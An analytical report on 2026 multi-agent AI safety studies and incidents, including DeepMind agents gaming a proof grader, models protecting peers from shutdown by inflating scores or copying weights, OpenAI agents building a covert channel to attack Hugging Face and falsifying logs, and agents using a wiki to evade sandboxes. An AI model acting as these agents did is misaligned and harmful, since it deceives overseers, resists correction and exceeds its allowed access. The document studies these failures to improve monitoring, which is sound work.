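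The agents could post on a public board, send one another direct messages and study a shared library. Whenever the grading program accepted a proof, the system added it to the library. Each agent's instructions forbade cheating and warned that an attempt to bypass the grader would earn no credit. But The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that only the grader enforced this rule.

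The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had proved 37 statements. Then an agent called prover-theta found that it could redefine the symbols in a statement so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The text of the statement stayed the same, so the grader accepted the invalid proof. About 27 minutes later, the agents had used this trick to pass the other 34. The Next Web and Clark agree on these figures, but both take them from DeepMind's paper, so neither confirms the other. The Indian Express credits the discovery to a group of agents rather than one.

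The agents proved a statement about every 92 seconds before the discovery and "solved" one every 48 seconds after it. They had presumably proved the easier statements first, so their pace should have slowed. An alarm that tracked only the success rate might have caught the cheating without reading any messages.

The cheating first spread through finished work. Agents looking in the library for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs, worked out why the grader had accepted them and copied the method into their own notes. It then spread further through direct messages, so a monitor that read only messages would have missed the start. The store of past solutions in Kumar and colleagues' repair system could spread a bad repair in the same way if the repair passed its tests and the planner later used it as a model.

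| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused, and objected or raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on honest proofs until no statements were left |

The 14% in the headline understates how readily agents cheated, because most of them never learned of the flaw. Of the 38 that did, 14 (37%) cheated.

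The converts began cheating partly because the system permanently locked each statement to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so honest agents lost statements they were still working on. One convert wrote that the warning against cheating "now appears to be a bluff", since other agents had ignored it without consequence. A developer who had tested such an agent alone might have seen it refuse to cheat and concluded that it was safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members.

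### Objections that nobody read in time

The agent prover-beta audited the library and told three other agents in direct messages that the accepted proofs contained no mathematics. It filed formal complaints and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving until somebody restored the integrity of the exercise. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in its own test file, declined to exploit it, and posted a public warning. Other agents asked the organizers to revoke the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems, and several proposed technical fixes.

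The agents sent their complaints to a feedback address that they believed reached the organizers. Nobody monitored it during the run, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards. The agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize the agent that had submitted it.

The channels that spread the cheating also exposed it, but the exposure had little effect. One of Drexler's conditions for disrupting collusion is that a single defector can spoil it. Here 24 agents refused to take part, but this did not stop the collusion, because the grader accepted the fraudulent proofs regardless of what anyone wrote about them.

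A member of staff who saw a complaint and stopped the run 15 minutes after the discovery could have saved part of the exercise. If the cheats had worked at a steady pace, they would have taken about 19 of the 34 statements by then, leaving about 15. The system could have reacted faster by automatically withholding any disputed proof from the library. But any agent could then delay a rival with a false complaint, so the developer might also require a second agent to reproduce the fault.

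An agent that reports a flaw may still be dishonest. Clark notes that some of the converts submitted descriptions of the flaw and proposed fixes even though they had used it. A warning can also spread the problem, and prover-rho's public post named the type of trick. Another whistleblower, prover-phi, wrote that the organizers had planted the open problems to test for cheating. If other agents also suspected a test, the study may overstate how many would object during ordinary work.

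### Whether to provide channels or forbid them

DeepMind's researchers expect agents to find new flaws in the grader faster than developers can repair them, so they think fixing the grader is not enough. They propose penalties that increase with repeated offences, ways to settle disputes, and rules that the agents help to make. The proposal draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries.

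They argue that taking away agents' legitimate communication channels only encourages the agents to build hidden ones. They say developers should instead provide "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels" (quoted in The Indian Express). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly argues that once agents are communicating, an overseer can use their channels to look for deception and perhaps to intervene.

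The study supports part of this argument. Because the library and messages were open to inspection, agents could detect the fraud, and researchers could later reconstruct how it spread and why some agents joined in. But every agent had sanctioned channels, so the study could not test whether agents without them would have built their own. The evidence that they would comes from incidents in which agents built unsanctioned channels, and those incidents have no comparison group.

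The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. That seems only half right, because although prover-theta found the flaw by itself, other agents learned it from the library, and at least one started cheating because it saw others getting away with it. Without a library, fewer agents would probably have cheated, although prover-theta could still have claimed many statements alone.

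A fair test would run several groups of agents with open channels and several without, all using the same flawed grader. Researchers could then compare how many agents cheat, how many build hidden channels and how soon an overseer notices. The Next Web says that the cheating recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke, but repeating one setup cannot show what would have happened under a different one.

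The recommendation also suits some systems better than others. A hundred agents doing open-ended research have good reasons to consult one another, and a ban would hinder their work and be hard to enforce. A tester that only has to return a list of errors has little use for a message board, so its developer loses little by not providing one. Even with a monitored channel, agents can use a hidden one to conceal some messages.

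### Models that protected other models from shutdown

In the DeepMind study, agents audited one another without being assigned to. Developers often assign auditing to a component, such as the reviewer in the repair system. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether a model would audit faithfully if an honest judgment would lead to another model's shutdown.

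The researchers, from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, set their scenarios in a fictional company called OpenBrain. The tested model played a critic, and its instructions, files or memory included information about how well it had worked with another model, its peer. Nobody asked it to protect the peer. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the six scenarios.

| The critic's task | What would follow from doing it faithfully | How the critic could protect its peer |
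|---|---|---|
| Grade a year of financial losses | The lowest grade, which triggers the peer's shutdown | Raise the grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers | A score below the level needed to stay in service | Mark wrong answers as right |
| The same, with access to a settings file | The same | Switch off the shutdown mechanism |
| The same, sometimes with monitoring | The critic has to carry out the shutdown | Comply only when monitored |
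| Move recent files off a server due to close | The peer's weights stay behind, because the file is too old | Move the weights anyway |
| Delete files to free space | The peer's weights disappear | Copy them to another server first |

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all seven models in the first version of the study protected peers at significant rates: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. A later version added Claude Opus 4.5, with the same result. In the most extreme results, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a peer with a good record in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%.

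Claude Haiku 4.5 often openly refused to complete the task instead. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer should have a chance to appeal. A refusal still obstructs the overseer, but unlike an inflated score, which looks like a finished job, it lets the overseer know to give the job to someone else.

The scenarios were contrived, which limits what we can infer from the rates. Each one tied a single decision directly to a peer's survival, and the good peer came with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research which found that models' attempts to avoid their own shutdown almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, said her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied peers' weights when it ran in real software that companies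 use to build agents, though the situation was still invented.

The replication tested five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, with models protecting peers more when those peers had better records, but it could not confirm the size of the effect. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. With about 50 runs per condition, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so chance alone may not explain the larger gap. Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup and also got different results, possibly because Google had updated the model.

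The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in the test protected people about as much as they protected other models. This counts against the idea that the models were loyal to AI systems in particular. A general reluctance to cause harm, or imitation of stories about loyal colleagues, could produce the same results. Song said her team did not know the cause.

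### Using one component to judge another

Whatever the cause, a judge that inflates scores is a poor safeguard. The experiments suggest withholding the information that prompted the inflation. A reviewer can assess a patch without knowing which component wrote it, how well it has worked with that component or what will happen if the patch fails. Hiding only the fact that the author is an AI would probably not help, since the models protected people too.

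Developers could measure the bias in their own systems by running a reviewer twice, from the same saved state, on the same set of faulty patches. Only in the second run would they tell the reviewer that a failed patch will lead to the coder's replacement. If the reviewer passes 5% of the patches in the first run and 30% in the second, the threat of replacement is distorting its judgment.

Spot checks can also catch inflated marks. Suppose a peer has answered 9 of 20 questions correctly and needs 12 to stay in service, so the judge marks three wrong answers as right. An overseer who rechecks five of the 20 answers at random has a 60% chance of finding at least one false mark. If the overseer picks the five at random from the 12 answers marked right, the chance rises to 84%, because all three false marks are among those 12.

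The judge's chain of thought may also reveal that it is protecting a peer. In the replication, an AI classifier found that in 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and then justified the decision. But in the original study, the researchers had told the models that nobody would monitor their reasoning, and a model might write less if it expected someone to read it.

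Looking for only one kind of protection can give a misleading result. In the replication, the combined rate of misbehaviour hardly changed across three stages of training an open model, OLMo-3-7B (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1). But the rate for copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate for complying only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tracked only copied weights would have seen a large improvement. This was one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

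Even an unbiased judge can go wrong by trusting what another component writes. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that reported deleting confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible. The reviewer in a repair system should therefore look at the patch and the test results rather than rely on the coder's account of them.

### Slang that arose without training

Joint training can push components towards a private language. Emergence, an AI company in New York, also saw unfamiliar language develop among agents whose models it was not training at the time. Its 2026 study, the second season of its Emergence World project, placed agents in eight simulated societies of ten members each. The agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted, in most cases for 16 days. Seven societies each used models from a single developer, and the eighth mixed models from different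 developers.

Individual agents introduced new expressions, and others adopted them. Agents in one society began to call independent reviewers "cold hands". Agents running on DeepSeek's models used "forge-smith" for a program that made tools for others. In the society that used Mistral's models, agents used variations on "the ledger remembers" about 5,000 times to warn that past conduct would count against an agent. Satya Nitta, the company's executive chair, told reporters that nobody had instructed the agents to invent a language.

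The Russian outlet The Insider reports that 40% of messages were unclear in the Gemini society, 35% in the OpenAI society and 30% in the Claude society. Other language models rated the messages, with instructions to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. Human readers might understand more or fewer of them. The Greek site Gazzetta gives a higher range of 40% to 55% without explaining the difference.

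The physicist Andrea Baronchelli has spent two decades studying how groups settle on shared words. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) was not surprised that some conventions emerged, because agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier exchanges can use a common expression instead of explaining everything again. But he warned that Emergence had run each society only once, so nobody knows how reliably such slang recurs.

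Controlled experiments give the general point firmer support. In a 2025 study that Baronchelli worked on, groups of 24 to 200 agents met in random pairs and picked a name from a list. Agents received a reward when their choices matched and a penalty when they did not, according to City St George's' *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet a whole group could settle on one name. This is less surprising than the Emergence result because the agents there had no such reward for matching.

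Time pressure may also encourage shorthand. *GlossoGen* (2026) compared agents that had 2,000 seconds with agents that had 150. It measured the perplexity of their messages, which is higher when a model trained on English predicts the text less well. The agents with more time wrote messages closer to ordinary English. Those with less time failed in most runs, and the messages from their successful runs would have been hard for most people to decode. Niall Curry of the University of Birmingham suggested a similar motive for the slang in Emergence's societies, since shorter messages could save computing power, according to iDNES.cz's *AI si vytváří vlastní jazyk. Lidem může ztížit dohled nad jejím chováním*.

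A perplexity check would be poor at detecting slang made of common words, such as "cold hands", and could wrongly flag a genuine list of file names.

### Telling jargon from concealment

Some coverage of the Emergence study presented the slang as a way to keep people out. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) did this, although it also explained what several of the terms appeared to mean. Emergence cautions that shared jargon does not by itself indicate an intention to hide information, and Baronchelli agrees that the study did not show deliberate hiding. There have been similar scares before. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compares claims that agents on a social network had asked for an encrypted channel with an earlier alarm about bots inventing a "secret language".

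One reported episode in the Emergence study looks more like concealment. According to Gazzetta, after agents running on Claude were forbidden to communicate with outsiders, they stopped using the word "contact" and encoded their messages so they could continue. If the account is accurate, the agents changed their wording because of a rule, and the change helped them break it. But this is a brief second-hand report that omits the number of agents involved and the content of their messages.

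An overseer could look for the same pattern by comparing how often messages are unclear on permitted and forbidden subjects. If the rate is 30% for both, the agents probably just write that way. If it is 30% for permitted subjects but 80% for forbidden ones, the overseer has reason to investigate. To sort the messages by subject, the overseer would need evidence beyond their wording, such as the files an agent opened or the tools it used just afterwards.

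Innocent jargon still weakens oversight. If a random 30% of messages are unclear, only about 17% of five-message jobs will have a fully readable record. A monitor that flags every unclear message would then raise far too many alarms, and one that ignores unclear messages would let a colluding component easily hide what it is communicating.

Slang needs memory to build up, so it is unlikely to develop in the repair system. In a system whose agents keep their memories, an overseer could occasionally replace one with a newcomer and see whether the newcomer can follow the messages it receives. If it has to ask what "cold hands" means, the overseer can start a glossary from the other agents' answers and check those answers against what the agents then do.

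## Incident records from 2026

The agents in the laboratory studies used channels that researchers had given them. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI made their own channel inside the company and used it to plan an attack on another company. A few weeks earlier, agents that were probably also OpenAI's had turned a public wiki into a message board. Both groups left long written records of what they told one another without being asked to communicate.

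The attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face has the fuller record. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

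### How isolated agents found one another

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that should have cut it off from the internet and the other agents. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model had the safeguards that block hacking in OpenAI's products.

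Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others.

All the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages and did not hide one user's activity from another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents there, found that it could create folders, and used a folder's name to ask for help. Others replied in the same way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had made a side channel out of a server that OpenAI had provided for a legitimate purpose and that they needed for their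 work.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, the records of everything they did, and reject any flag they had not earned in the intended way. Much of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to get past this check. OpenAI was not running one, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

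### How they divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived. It had the same impossible task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The new agent then issued hundreds of assignments. These made up close to 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took over. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this agent.

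It assigned other agents to work on three ways past the imagined check: replacing the program they had to attack with an easier one, altering the records of their own actions, and interfering with the scorer. Some agents looked for others that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the rest useful information.

The agents also made rules under which a job could have an owner and any agent could call a hold or a veto. These rules sometimes worked. When one owner went silent, a teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and took over only after nobody objected. Another agent gave the board about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and then went ahead. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically.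 By the end of that day, 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages.

The attack grew out of the work on the scorer. Agents targeted Hugging Face in search of records of earlier test runs that might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. After another agent reproduced this and posted the method, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the servers. OpenAI reports that they eventually ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

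About 700 of the 1,200 agents (about 58%) took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly, though some may have done little. The overall share is lower probably in part because many agents had stopped running by then.

The attack lost most of its force by accident at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once. These included all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

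### Why they joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's apparent reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
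| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, only a quarter of the agents joined because of an assignment or an agreed division of labour. An overseer who blocked the coordinators' orders would probably not have kept most of the other agents out, because they could see what was happening on the board.

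Agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out. The agents accepted some limits, but they looked to one another to set them. A third agent, which had access to an email account on a hacked machine, asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed.

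A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six of OpenAI's agents that considered telling a person, and none that tried. One noted that it had no user to notify. Many agents in the DeepMind swarm did complain to the organizers, but they had an address to write to. OpenAI's agents might have acted differently if they'd had an obvious way to report problems, although nobody has tested this.

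The agents' willingness to help the group complicates any safeguard that relies on self-interest. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and the investigators did not notice any that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run for an experiment, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already lost its chance of a good score, so it seemed to have little to lose. An overseer who offers a reward for exposing a plot cannot assume that every agent will weigh the reward selfishly, particularly an agent that thinks its own task is hopeless.

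### What the messages were worth to an overseer

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, so a single message between any two of them proved that the isolation had failed, and an overseer could see this without understanding the message. This is an advantage of forbidding a channel altogether, because when components are allowed to exchange messages, the monitor has to work out which ones are harmful.

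Despite the number of messages, a small team could also have kept up with them if someone had assigned it to read them. Participants who used AGDebugger read about eight messages a minute. At that rate, one person would need two and a half hours to read the first 1,188 messages and about 131 hours to read all 63,000 or so, not counting the files.

The files would have been harder to read. Agents split them into pieces to fit the board, and these pieces made up about 87% of its 1.2 million entries. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. Most were compressed archives and only 28 were in a format used for encrypted data, so the difficulty came from splitting and compression, with little sign that the agents were trying to hide the contents.

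The messages were mostly English words joined by underscores, and they were full of labels that the agents had coined. The founder's first request ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which meant that the flaw the agent had to exploit was useless because no other part of the program used its output. "Poisoned" described an agent that had already seen its flag and believed it could therefore no longer pass the check. Other agents picked up such terms at once, but until their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", the name of an agent, was a stage in some large project.

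Their progress roughly shows how much an overseer can learn from messages without the senders' reasoning. By the end of the second visit, they had the whole board but transcripts for only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. They could sort the messages into types and follow the spread of customs such as personal mailboxes, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly all the transcripts. They could then trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and identify which project each message belonged to. The board recorded who asked whom to do what, but the reasons were mainly in the chains of thought.

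In their chains of thought, agents plainly discussed how to deceive the scorer. They put great effort into altering the record of their actions, but the investigators found no attempt to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that the agents may never have learned to expect a scorer to read their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize models for what they write there. If that is right, it supports keeping monitors' verdicts out of training.

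### The monitoring that was missing

In July, OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it says it had used them mainly on its employees' coding agents rather than on research workloads such as this test. The hacking safeguards were off because the company wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It also did not use the "auto-review" it recommends to customers, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

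OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on 19 July, eight days after the breach, so the claimed improvement is more than nine days.

Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim, which was outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when its staff knew what to look for, and gives no false-alarm rate. With 20,000 agents running, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would page the security team about 200 times. But according to OpenAI's timeline, the first message after the server's rebuild came at 16:01 on 8 July and the first breach at 04:38 on 11 July. A simple alarm for any communication between agents could therefore have given two and a half days' warning.

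People had already seen the behaviour and let it continue, so a better monitor would not have been enough. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about an earlier run of the same test. The responders discovered that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. It rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the first board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's report as an admission that it missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

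OpenAI now expects the people it pages about a serious alert to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than any improvement in detection would, but it will be disruptive if false alarms are common.

### Falsified logs

In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had made the record of an action differ from what they had done. The investigators counted at least 96 such transcripts and think the true number is somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases they knew about. All the falsifications they saw were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

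OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different logs, or OpenAI may be referring to attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which Wijk and colleagues never saw succeed either. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

Even a small share of false records matters to an investigator who must combine many of them. If 7% of transcripts contain something false, a random sample of ten has about a 52% chance of including at least one of them. The falsified part may well be trivial, as it was here, but the investigator cannot know that without checking.

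A log is reliable evidence only if the agents it describes cannot alter it. In the software-repair system, the developer's own software should record each message as it passes and store the record where no component can write to it. Messages between components also allow a check that a single agent's log of its own actions does not, because the sender and the receiver can each keep a record. If the planner's record of what it sent differs from the coder's record of what it received, at least one is wrong, though the two components could still collude to falsify both.

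The message board was not a safe record either, because agents could post under any name and had regained control of the server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy the investigators used. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw none succeed, and they think it unlikely that much was changed before the copy was made.

Records can also mislead by leaving things out. Most of the transcripts were missing some activity, often because a sandbox had reset and lost its recent history. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

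### How far to trust the investigation

Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days they had planned. They began with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, and rewrote much of the report each time they received more. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they reviewed came from the last week of that period. The review's scope excluded the message boards that had appeared during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response.

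OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

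The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, a more unusual weakness because agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages, too many for three people to check. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case did not make clear that an agent had given malicious code an innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

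This is the earlier problem of a reviewer that shares the coder's weights, on a much larger scale. The figures for motives and falsified transcripts depend on the model's judgment, but the basic facts, such as the number of messages and the breach itself, do not. Hugging Face's account also supports part of the timeline. A second analysis by a model from another developer, even of a sample, would make those figures more credible.

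### A message board on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the site is 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. In late August 2026 two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the site while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized behaviour by AI agents. They gave their report to Reuters, which first reported the story in early September.

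According to tbreak (2026), agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. Initially they posted little more than lists of links. In June they began to address one another and pool their answers. A timeline by the software developer Simon Willison shows about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June, then none from 22 June until a final burst on another subject on 1 and 2 July.

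Reports differ on the scale. Reuters gives more than 15,000 edits, and ICT Business gives nearly 17,000 edits and about 18,000 posts. These figures are compatible if some edits contained more than one post. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts appeared under 3,700 different names. The agents chose these names, so the number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700. The posts average about five per name, compared with more than 50 messages per agent on the Artifactory board, so many visits to the wiki may have been brief.

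The agents shared test answers and ways around their sandbox restrictions. They also discussed how to attack the wiki itself and how to pose as its moderators. Business Today (2026) adds that they talked about hiding their behaviour and preserving their messages after a shutdown.

A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, nearly three months before the researchers did, but took them for spam and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand. On 19 June the agents worked out the order in which the moderator was deleting pages and began making backup copies that would last longer. Anyone could read the board, but that did not help until someone suspected what the messages were. Deleting pages also destroyed evidence without stopping the agents. An overseer at a component boundary can preserve the evidence by saving a message before blocking it.

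The evidence linking the activity to OpenAI is not conclusive. According to Ars Technica, the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but anyone can write that on a public wiki. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses heavily, but so do many other companies. OpenAI reported very similar behaviour in its account of message boards in its own training runs from May onwards. However, Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, so the behaviour alone does not identify the developer.

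OpenAI's reaction adds some support for attributing the messages to its agents. According to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*, sources told Reuters that the company had known about the activity for weeks without disclosing it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in the report on that incident. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* quotes the company as promising to review the researchers' findings and denying that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Together, the evidence makes OpenAI's agents the likely authors, but it does not establish which model they ran on or what tasks they had.

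The delay also led Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, to ask whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress and whether the affair proved that AI companies need mandatory rules (Fortune, 2026).

### Whether agents build channels because they have none

DeepMind's researchers argued that agents without approved channels will make hidden ones. OpenAI's agents had no approved channel in these tests and made a hidden one, which is consistent with this argument. However, the history of this behavior complicates that explanation.

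OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off. On 12 May, an agent in training could not reach a file it needed and left a note on Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and writing their own. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

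The agents may therefore have looked for a channel partly because they had learned from using an approved one that other agents are useful. The incidents cannot show whether a monitored channel would have kept them off Artifactory, but they suggest that a developer who trains components to cooperate should check what those components do when they have no way to cooperate.

### What broad agents can show about bounded components

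These agents had little in common with the components of a repair system. Each had a whole task to itself, a wide range of tools and, in many cases, several days to work. Most of those in the attack were copies of one model, and they met nearly all of Drexler's conditions for successful collusion. The incidents do not test his claim that a different arrangement would prevent collusion, because nobody ran the same tasks with narrow components and restricted messages.

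The rates from this incident also can't be applied elsewhere. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the main board, but most of the others may never have found it. Nearly all those that had spent several hours there joined the attack. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Those agents used the same model, so a developer can change the rate greatly without changing the model.

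A channel could arise in the same way between bounded components. The separate sandboxes did not isolate the agents, because every agent could write to the same server and see what others had written. The four components of a repair system might well install their packages from one server too. Limiting the tester to eight fault codes would achieve little if the tester could leave the coder a note in a folder name. A developer has to treat any place that one component can write to and another can read as a channel, and close it or monitor it. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes.

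The incidents also bear on how easily copies of one model agree on a convention. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand a message that seemed to lack the context they needed, perhaps because the sender and receiver were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. At least two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. No message ever reached the first mailbox, but the second agent's idea spread. This supports the earlier suspicion that the need for a shared convention gives little protection when components are copies that can keep trying. But the agents developed these conventions openly, and the investigators report no codes hidden in innocent-looking text, so the incident provides little evidence about how often agents would use steganography.

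Agents turned to the board mostly when they had work they could not do and no accepted way of saying so. The coder in a repair system may also receive an instruction it cannot carry out. Its developer can let it reply "this cannot be done", which adds one answer to a short list of permitted replies and gives the overseer something useful to read. It is unknown whether that option would have kept the ExploitGym agents from looking for help elsewhere.
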